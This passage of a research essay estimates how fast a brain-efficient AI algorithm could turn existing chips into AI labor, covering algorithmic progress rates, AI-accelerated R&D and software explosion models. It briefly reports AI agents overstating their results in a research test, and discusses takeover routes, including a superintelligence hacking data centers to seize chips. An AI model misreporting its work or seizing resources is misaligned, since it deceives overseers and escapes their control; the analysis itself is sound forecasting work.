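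Chess shows that a large overhang can exist for years while programmers use it up in small steps. Chess is weaker evidence about a new paradigm, because most of the gain came from refining one method, searching through possible moves.

### Stalls and bursts in other technologies

Heninger searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases of steady progress that paused and then rapidly returned to its earlier trend. He drew on a database with 135 entries and 21 case studies by AI Impacts.

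The closest match was the land speed record. It didn't change from 1939 to 1947 and rose little until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, and private buyers could get them more easily after 1958. A jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. The record then rose very rapidly for two years, but it didn't quite get back to the prewar trend, and the gains soon stopped. Heninger notes that few people put much money into fast cars. If the record had mattered more, someone might have used a jet engine earlier.

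Other cases gave even less support to the idea. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended in 1933 than before it began, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, although Heninger found no good data on production costs. Supporters of nuclear power hope that looser rules would cut construction costs by a factor of ten, back to the level of the 1960s, rather than by the factor of a million that extrapolating the mid-1960s trend would give.

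Heninger studied pauses that governments or wars impose. He set aside fields that stall for technical reasons until someone finds a new approach, though these are closer to the case of a brain-efficient algorithm. Two of his examples did stall for technical reasons. Progress in optical cables stalled because the next generation needed three changes at once, while most earlier generations had needed one. When engineers managed all three, performance rose quickly and caught up with the old trend. Particle accelerators also improved slowly whenever a design neared its limits and quickly when a new design replaced it.

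So a burst of progress is quite possible when several missing pieces have to come together, as in Byrnes's picture of the brain's algorithm. But the cables only returned to their trend. Heninger's explanations for why overhangs are rare also apply mostly to bans. He argues that bans tend to last, that investors and skilled people leave a banned field, and that suppliers then have less reason to improve its inputs. None of this is happening to AI, where companies are buying chips as fast as they can.

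### How quickly do learning algorithms improve?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months, with a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months. If the best human-level algorithm began 1,000 times less efficient than a brain and improved at that rate, the central estimate is that it would match the brain's efficiency in 6.6 years, with a range of 20 months to 18 years.

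An average like this can hide a few large steps. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain the estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations from small models to see how much worse the models became. These innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that others accounted for less than another tenfold. According to *Linkpost on the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a summary of the research, most of the total came from innovations that help more as training runs get larger.

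Byrnes names the two most important of these changes. One is the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other is a 2022 correction to how developers divide computation between model size and training data. To illustrate the effect, he supposes that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at the size of 2025 models as at the size of 2018 models. The usual method of measuring progress would then record a tenfold improvement between those years even if nobody had changed the algorithm.

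Byrnes estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 add up to perhaps a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. He thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data or better use of particular chips. Gains from using a chip well have a ceiling, since utilization can't exceed 100%. He suspects that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts some of these gains twice when he puts progress at about fourfold a year. For example, a company's utilization might fall from 60% to 40% when it buys more chips, and its engineers might then bring it back to 60%. Someone could count that recovery as a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, but the net effect is only that the company has more chips running at the same utilization as before.

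Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Nanochat costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. He guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from using the hardware better. He chose these factors to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible.

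When Byrnes sorts the improvements, he leaves out methods such as training a model to reason by rewarding correct answers, because he doesn't think they are measurable as efficiency. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* objects that a much smaller model with this training can match a larger one without it, which is a gain in efficiency by any ordinary definition.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) includes such methods and finds a much higher rate. Among models from 2023 to 2025, the computation needed to catch up with a given level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. But a commenter on the post says the result depends mainly on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of computation to make up for inefficient algorithms, and it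 is easier to catch up with an inefficient model than to improve on an efficient one.

This table shows how long a thousandfold gain would take at each rate:

| What the rate measures | Gain per year | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithms since 2018 (Byrnes's guess) | 1.3-fold | about 25 years |
| Stockfish, 2013 to 2021 | 1.5-fold | 16 years |
| Training of language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold | 6.6 years |
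| Amodei's estimate | 4-fold | 5 years |
| Catching up with recent models, 2023 to 2025 | 16-fold to 60-fold | 1.7 to 2.5 years |

Most of these rates are for training, but the number of AIs that the world's chips can run depends on the computation needed to run each one. Byrnes accepts an estimate that, for language models of a given quality, this computation has been falling about threefold a year. He thinks the main cause is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger and better one. Someone would have to build a large human-level AI before distillation could produce a smaller one, so distillation would make the change more gradual.

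Byrnes concludes that the history of language models slightly favors his view. If most of the gain came from one new design and later refinements added little, the next new design might also deliver most of its benefit early. But the Transformer, a sudden invention, led to about five years of gradual progress, because developers had to build larger and larger models to benefit from it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the experiments in the 2017 Transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could do in little more than a day, while training GPT-4 took about 500,000 times as much.

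That is the best historical argument for the gradualists. Byrnes replies that a brain-like AI wouldn't need the same buildup, since its small training runs would let developers test and improve it much faster. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* is more cautious, treating the importance of scale as weak evidence that past rates are a poor guide to future ones.

Barnett's data do support Byrnes on who could make the discovery. Barnett cataloged 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more computation than GPT-2's training took, or with only eight H100s. Nine needed almost no computation because they did the same mathematics more efficiently, so testing them required no large training run.

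These numbers understate the computation researchers used, because they leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount has also grown about 2.5-fold a year. Even so, a small group could plausibly find an important new algorithm. Whether it could develop the algorithm into a human-level AI depends on how much the algorithm gains from scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* notes that the innovations that helped DeepSeek-V3 most were ones that work best at large scale.

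### What AI added to AI research in 2026

All these rates come from research that people did mostly without AI, but AI now does a growing share of such research. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain it.

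The estimate is uncertain. The speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analyzes the tests, and it falls to 1.4-fold if models from other labs are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further.

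A small experiment gives similar evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

If AI doubled the pace at which algorithms become more efficient, a threefold gain each year would become a ninefold one. A thousandfold gain would then take about three years instead of six. Progress would still be gradual, but institutions would have half as long to adapt. This calculation is only an illustration, because METR measured what models can do rather than how much computation they need.

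AI has been much less successful at inventing new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which agents tried to find a training technique as good as one that people had recently published. That technique, SDPO, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the SDPO paper, and they ran experiments that cost thousands of dollars in GPU time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the gain from SDPO and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results in their reports.

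The test covers only one technique, so it can't show how often agents would succeed at others. But its result fits with METR's findings if AI mainly speeds up work toward a target someone has already defined. Labs would then run out of small improvements to language models sooner, without necessarily finding a new paradigm much sooner. If someone did discover one, the remaining gap would close in a jump.

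In 2025, Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers, to explain why a valuable discovery might not have happened yet. Mathematicians had failed to prove it despite a $1 million prize, and Byrnes wasn't sure that billions of dollars spent over a decade would have changed that. Researchers proved it with AI in November 2026. His point still holds, because the conjecture was provable even while mathematicians were failing to prove it. Similarly, a long, unsuccessful search for a better learning algorithm doesn't show that none exists. But the proof suggests that AI could shorten such a search.

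The proof is harder to reconcile with what Byrnes says about language models. He argued that existing human knowledge is a natural ceiling for them, and that their role in research would remain like a search engine's. If the AI behind the proof was a language model, as the leading systems are, it helped produce knowledge that no person had, which a search engine can't do. That is a strong reason to doubt the ceiling, at least in mathematics.

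It doesn't show that language models can do everything Byrnes expects of human-level AI, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Mathematics also suits them unusually well, because a computer can check every step of a proof, so a model can make many attempts and learn from the ones that work. But researchers can test a new learning algorithm only by training models with it, and a small experiment may make a good idea look worthless if its advantage appears only at large scale.

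## How quickly could existing chips be turned into useful AI labor?

A company that discovered a brain-efficient algorithm could probably train its first human-level AI within weeks and run copies on all its own chips soon afterwards. It would need months or years to get most of the world's other chips, because people are already using them. The value of the extra AIs would depend on the work. Ten times as many AIs could translate ten times as many documents, but they wouldn't make discoveries ten times as fast.

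### Raising the first mind

A new brain-like AI would start out knowing almost nothing, so it would need something like an upbringing. If this required as much computation as a person's brain performs in 20 years (about 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds), the total would be 6 × 10²² FLOP for a brain running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, or 6 × 10²³ FLOP at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A thousand H100s at 40% utilization perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so they could finish in about 2 days in the first case and 18 days in the second.

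These times assume the AI can take in experience as fast as the chips can process it. It would have to learn 400 times as fast as a child to finish in 18 days, and 4,000 times as fast to finish in 2 days.

Byrnes's estimate of a couple of weeks implies a speed-up of about 500 over a human upbringing. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he assumes a factor of at least 100, partly because the AI could think faster than a person and have many experiences in parallel, and partly because human childhood is inefficient as training. A factor of 100 would make the upbringing last ten weeks. He also expects researchers to use something like ten H100s. At 40% utilization, these would need six months to perform the 6 × 10²² FLOP of a human upbringing, so his estimate holds only if the AI needs less than a tenth of that computation. But a company could perform all of it in two weeks with about 130 H100s.

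An AI may not be able to learn about the world this quickly. To an AI running at 400 times human speed, a person who took ten seconds to answer a question would seem to take more than an hour, and a plant that grew for a month would seem to take 33 years. Books, software and simulations don't impose such delays, so an AI could learn mathematics or programming much faster than it could learn laboratory work or management.

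Parallel experience would help with some of this. Fifty copies, each learning at ten times human speed, could together gather 500 years of experience in a year, if developers found a way to combine what they learned. But a copy can't make much progress in calculus while another is still learning arithmetic. The copies could also teach each other without waiting for people. Byrnes mentions that children who grow up without a grammatical language create one, as deaf children did with Nicaraguan Sign Language.

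The AI wouldn't have to learn everything before it started work. Byrnes imagines asking a superintelligence about cryptocurrency, a subject its training never covered. It might spend a day reading and experimenting, equivalent to months or years of human study, and end up understanding the subject better than an expert. A human-level AI would need longer, but it could also learn much of a job after starting it.

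The first upbringing would probably go wrong. A company with a million chips could raise 1,000 AIs of different designs at once, but it would still have to wait for the results before improving the designs. Ten three-week rounds would take seven months. If the first version of the algorithm learned 1,000 times less efficiently than a person, as Greenblatt thinks possible, each round would need a much larger cluster.

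Once the company had successfully raised one AI, it could copy it. A thousand H100s could run 400 copies at human speed if each copy needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 4,000 if each needed 10¹⁴. Running more copies would require chips beyond those thousand.

### Getting the chips

The company could start with the chips it already controlled. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e in December 2025, enough to run 680,000 copies if each needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the chips ran at 40% utilization. Loading a different program onto a working server is quick. The company would mainly lose the chips' previous work, such as serving paying customers or training the next language model.

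Other companies' chips were hard to get for most of 2026. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that demand had overtaken supply by May, largely because AI agents can work for hours on a single request. AI companies were tightening their usage limits, and rents for the H100, a four-year-old design, had begun to soar after falling. Even researchers at Nvidia couldn't get as many GPUs as they wanted, according to Fortune (2026).

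Epoch AI estimated in May that the world's capacity to run models was growing 3.4 times a year, while the number of tokens companies processed was growing about tenfold. It also estimated that if every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Apple or staff at Meta, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce only about 500 million per second on requests with very long inputs.

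Chip rents have since fallen. 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) reports SemiAnalysis data showing that rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell 10% in November, the first monthly fall on record for most types of contract. SemiAnalysis attributes this to new supply rather than weaker demand. According to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), SpaceX had cut its rents for small clusters of Blackwell chips by up to 35%. Anthropic reportedly did not plan to renew its rental of about 50,000 H200s.

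The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* calls this a "sudden overhang of supply", where "overhang" just means chips that sellers can't find buyers for. A few days later, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some startups were quietly trying to rent out servers.

The chips on offer could run many AIs, though far fewer than the 16 million that all operating chips could run. By early December, a buyer could reserve 20,000 GB300s for use from February 2027. These are about as fast as 50,000 H100s, so they could run 20,000 copies at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, or 200,000 at 10¹⁴. The H200s that Anthropic is reportedly giving up could run the same number.

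The type of cluster the AIs need also matters. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, replied to the SemiAnalysis figures that rents were still rising steeply for large clusters with fast connections between chips, and had fallen mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs with slower connections. AIs that each fit on a few chips could use the cheaper clusters. If memory limits forced each AI to occupy 1,000 chips, the company would need large clusters with fast connections, which are still scarce.

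Most of the newest chips aren't on the open market. 凤凰网 reports that for much of 2026 nearly all new capacity went to large AI labs and cloud companies under contracts lasting up to five years. During a contract, the customer can still run a different program on the chips or rent them to someone else, as some startups are trying to do. The discoverer of the algorithm could also license it to companies that already had chips. That might be much faster than acquiring its own chips, but it would give other companies access to the algorithm.

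### Could the new AIs outbid the current users?

At 40% utilization, an AI that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would occupy 2.5 H100s. If a rush for chips pushed the rent of an H100 to $10 an hour, running the AI would cost $25 an hour. The hourly cost would be $2.50 at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and $2,500 at 10¹⁷. An hour of a software engineer's time costs $50 to $100. Companies running the new AIs could therefore outbid many current users of the chips if either of the two lower estimates of the brain's compute is right, but at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s they could cover the cost only with exceptionally valuable work.

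The first AIs would take the best-paid work that current models can't do. As their number grew, they would have to move into less valuable work, and competition among them would lower what customers paid. Chip rents would also rise because fewer chips were available. Some owners would therefore keep running ordinary language models. This suggests only part of the world's chips would switch quickly, unless the new AIs were useful enough to create a lot of new demand.

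Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could get chips faster. He says the world contains "free energy", meaning unexploited opportunities that an AI could use to gain power. Chips are an example if nobody has secured them against hacking or bid up their rent. Christiano has suggested that earlier, safe AIs could use up these opportunities before a dangerous AI arrived, but Byrnes thinks a superintelligence would find many that weaker AIs couldn't exploit. A company with only human-level AIs would normally have to rent chips and wait for existing contracts to expire, which a superintelligence could avoid by breaking into data centers.

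### Would the code run on those chips?

Researchers would probably develop the algorithm on Nvidia's GPUs, because those chips are so widely used. Much of the remaining compute is in other chips, such as Google's TPUs, and programmers would have to adapt the code to each design. Human-level AIs could help, so the work might take weeks or months rather than years. But if Cannell is right that GPUs handle brain-like connections very inefficiently, the chips might run far fewer AIs than their peak speed suggests, even with well-written code.

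If existing chips were a poor fit, companies would have to make new ones. Second Thoughts argues that chip factories can switch to new designs easily. Before ChatGPT, they made close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games, and some of that capacity could move to AI. Greenblatt and Mallen note that AI chips made up only about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the main manufacturer, at the time they wrote. Converting the rest from products such as phone chips would let AI chip production double a few more times without new factories.

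Memory could be scarcer than processors. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI would use more than half of the world's production of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Taking the rest from other products would less than double AI's supply. To increase it further, manufacturers would have to build more factories, which takes years.

### How much would the extra workers get done?

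Much office work consists of separate tasks that many workers can do at once. People already do most of this work on computers, so an AI could take over without new equipment. The number of robots would limit physical work, though Byrnes thinks remotely operated robots are already quite capable and inexpensive. Developers might also spend time studying the new AIs before releasing them to the public, and many customers would take longer to start using them.

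Research is harder to divide. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that a second team may only repeat what the first has done, and having the same idea twice is worth little more than having it once. He gives the example of a factory that makes robots. Its productivity couldn't be doubled in ten minutes no matter how many engineers joined today, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

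AI research has the same problem, because training runs contain calculations that depend on earlier ones. Extra chips can run more experiments at once but can't shorten every experiment. A million AI researchers would also have to divide up the work and learn from each other's results. That should be easier for AIs than for people, because new copies can start with all the knowledge of the old ones, and all the copies can share code and experiment records immediately.

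Copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together. Brain-like AIs might do better than copies of a language model because they would keep learning and could develop different views, but each would then need more memory of its own.

In a discussion under Greenblatt and Mallen's post, Greenblatt gives rough numbers for these effects. He assumes that having N times as many researchers is as good as making the original researchers N^0.7 times faster. Doubling the number of researchers is then as good as making them 1.6 times faster, and having 100 times as many is as good as making them 25 times faster. Making the original researchers think 100 times faster is therefore worth about four times as much as having 100 times as many, although the total amount of thinking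 is the same. An owner who wanted faster research would have good reason to run fewer AIs at high speed, as far as the chips' memory allowed.

### Workers and experiments on the same chips

AI researchers would also compete with their own experiments for chips. Greenblatt guesses that researchers with a tenth as much compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly. AI 2027's forecasters interviewed researchers who expected to be only 40% slower, which would make compute much less of a bottleneck. Greenblatt's guess corresponds to the formula

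pace of research ∝ compute^0.4 × labor^0.6,

where labor includes the discount for parallel work. He calls his argument sloppy, but the formula shows how large the losses could be. If a lab had 1,000 times as many researchers and the same compute for experiments, its research would go only about 18 times as fast. A lab that had to divide a fixed number of chips between AI researchers and experiments would make the fastest progress by giving about half to each.

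This formula has no ceiling, so enough labor could produce any speed. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines another formula that economists use, in which labor can't fully make up for missing compute. Measuring both against their starting levels and giving them equal weight, one version is

pace of research = (½ × labor^−0.2 + ½ × compute^−0.2)^−5.

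As labor grows without limit, its term shrinks to zero. If compute stays at 1, the pace then approaches 2⁵, or 32 times its starting value, a limit that even superintelligent researchers couldn't exceed. With 1,000 times as much labor, research would be about ten times as fast.

Under both formulas, a huge workforce makes research go 10 to 20 times faster, but nobody has tested either with close to 1,000 times as many researchers. Trammell proposes giving the same research problem to larger and larger teams of AI agents to find the size at which new members mostly repeat each other's work.

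Compute might limit research on brain-like AI less than it limits research on language models. If 1,000 H100s can train a brain-like AI in days, a lab with a million chips can test many designs at full scale. AIs doing the research would still have to wait for each training run to finish, however fast they thought.

### Forethought's model of a software explosion

A larger AI workforce could improve the algorithms it runs on, which would make the workforce even larger or more capable. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models this loop with compute held fixed. The model starts when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think at 30 times human speed, which would provide 900 times as much thinking as before.

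A company with 1,000 researchers would then need enough computing power to run 900,000 AIs at human speed. At 40% utilization, that would take 2.25 million H100e if each AI needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s it would take only 225,000, so several companies could each start the loop with chips they already have. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s nobody could start it, because it would take 225 million H100e, far more than exist.

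The model's outcome depends mainly on three numbers. The first is the initial speed-up from adding the AIs, which is between 2-fold and 32-fold, with a median of 8. Research bottlenecks keep it far below 900, and Greenblatt's formula would put it at about 32. Forethought estimated that software efficiency had recently been doubling every three months, so with the median speed-up it would double in about 11 days.

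Whether progress then accelerates depends on the returns to research, r. The model calculates the time for each doubling from the time for the one before:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1)).

Here p is lower when extra parallel labor helps less. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. With a p of 0.5, each doubling is 6% shorter than the last if r is 1.2, and 9% longer if r is 0.8. Forethought estimates that r is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2 and about a 60% chance of being above 1.

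Progress can't continue forever, so the model also needs an estimate of how far software is from its limits. Forethought assumes that software could become between a million and 10¹⁶ times more efficient, and lowers r as software approaches the limit. A gain of about 10,000 times would make a system trained with 10²⁸ FLOP as efficient as human learning. The rest would come from going beyond human learning, and Forethought admits that this part involves a lot of guesswork.

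Simulations with these ranges give the following chances:

| AI progress at recent rates | Chance it fits into a year | Chance it fits into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Three years of progress is roughly the difference between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT. Only about half of past progress came from software, so the model has to produce six years' worth of software improvements to count as three years of overall progress.

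The model assumes smooth trends and leaves out paradigm changes, so it doesn't describe the discovery of a brain-efficient algorithm, but it is more useful for estimating what might happen afterwards. A lab that had just matched the efficiency of human learning would already have gained the factor of 10,000, leaving room for a further improvement of between 100-fold and 10¹²-fold. At the low end, self-improvement would add only about two years' worth of progress before it ran out.

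### Physical limits and the length of a research cycle

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a similar loop, with a delay before each improvement helps researchers make the next one. It defines R as the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next cycle, and if R is below 1, the effect fades.

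However much research a lab does, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of R in each cycle. With an R of 2 and Burtsev's half-year cycle, it can at most double every six months. The length of an upbringing therefore matters even after the first AI exists. If a lab could raise and test a new generation in a month, the effect could double every month.

In Burtsev's scenarios, going from human-level AI to superintelligence takes anywhere from about five months with strong feedback to 53 years with weak feedback. He chose the numbers to show how the model behaves, so they aren't forecasts.

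He then supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing capacity as human-level AI, and that the world's effective capacity grows about 28% a year. In one scenario, getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would take 12 years if hardware were no obstacle. If the world had eight times the capacity needed for human-level AI when it arrived, hardware would not delay this. If the world had only twice the capacity needed, capacity would have to grow another 50-fold, which would take about 16 years.

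The stock of AI chips has recently grown much faster, by about 3.3 times a year. At that rate, a 50-fold increase would take a little over three years. With a brain-efficient algorithm, no increase would be necessary. If human-level AI needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the operating chips could run 16 million copies of it, or 160,000 copies of a superintelligence that needed 100 times as much computation. Physical limits would delay such a superintelligence only if its makers couldn't get enough chips or if it required far more computation than Burtsev assumes.

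### Overhang as one route among several

Greenblatt and Mallen ask whether a developer could build an AI capable of taking over the world without first using AI to raise chip production more than tenfold above its trend. They care because building new factories would slow progress, show everyone how powerful AI had become, and give chipmakers and their governments a say in what happened next.

They describe several ways a developer might get there without the factories. In the hardware overhang route, existing chip production is enough, and the developer buys many more chips after impressing investors or earning more revenue. The developer could instead find a large algorithmic advance, or AI could speed up AI research, either once or in a continuing loop. Ordinary progress might also be fast enough, especially if secrecy or regulation kept competitors behind.

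If AIs that clearly surpass top human experts arrive before 2040, Greenblatt and Mallen think there is about a 75% chance that one of these routes will be feasible, and about a 60% chance that a developer will take one. A brain-efficient algorithm would combine two of them, the algorithmic advance and the overhang. But their estimate covers all the routes together, so we can't infer much from it about how likely the overhang is to matter by itself.

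A commenter finds these chances too high. AI has so far improved through a combination of more chips, more spending and better algorithms. Algorithms have always been easier to scale up than chip production, and the commenter sees no reason why they should suddenly outpace the other two. This is a fair objection to expecting an explosion from ordinary progress, but it is weaker against the possibility of a new paradigm, which by definition would break with the past trend.

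### Thorstad's objections

In a paper that Harris summarizes, the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the broader idea that AI will improve itself until it is far more intelligent than people. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that the slowest part of a process holds back the rest, and that computers eventually reach physical limits. He also thinks that enormous improvements in hardware have produced much smaller gains in intelligence. He concludes that such an extraordinary claim needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered.

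Forethought's model includes versions of the first three objections, through r, the fixed supply of compute and the limit on software. Even so, a large acceleration is more likely than not in the model's results, though ten years' worth of progress in one year is unlikely. The disagreement is therefore partly about numbers that nobody has measured well. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a Georgetown University policy research center's report on an expert workshop, found no consensus on how fast or how important the automation of AI research would be.

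Thorstad's objections apply to repeated self-improvement, but a brain-efficient algorithm would increase the amount of AI labor even without repeated self-improvement. His points about ideas and bottlenecks would limit how quickly the new AIs made discoveries but have little effect on how many routine tasks they could do.

### From days to years

This timeline assumes that the discoverer has as many chips as OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and that the algorithm works well on them. The times are rough estimates, and some of the steps could overlap:

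| Step | Likely time | AIs at human speed, if each needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Raise one AI on 1,000 H100s | 18 days of computation, or several months with failed attempts | 400 on the same chips |
| Copy it to the company's other chips | days to weeks | up to 680,000 |
| Rent chips that are on the market | weeks to months | tens of thousands more |
| Adapt the code to other types of chip | weeks to months | no increase until owners switch |
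| Persuade or outbid most other owners | months to years | up to 16 million in total |
| Convert factories that make other chips | months to years | a few further doublings |
| Build new factories | years | depends on investment |

If the brain performs only 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the numbers of AIs in the first, second, third and fifth rows are ten times as high, and one upbringing on 1,000 H100s takes 2 days instead of 18. At 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, those numbers are a hundredth as high, and the upbringing would take five years. The company could still finish in 18 days by using 100,000 H100s, but its 1.7 million H100e could run only 6,800 AIs.
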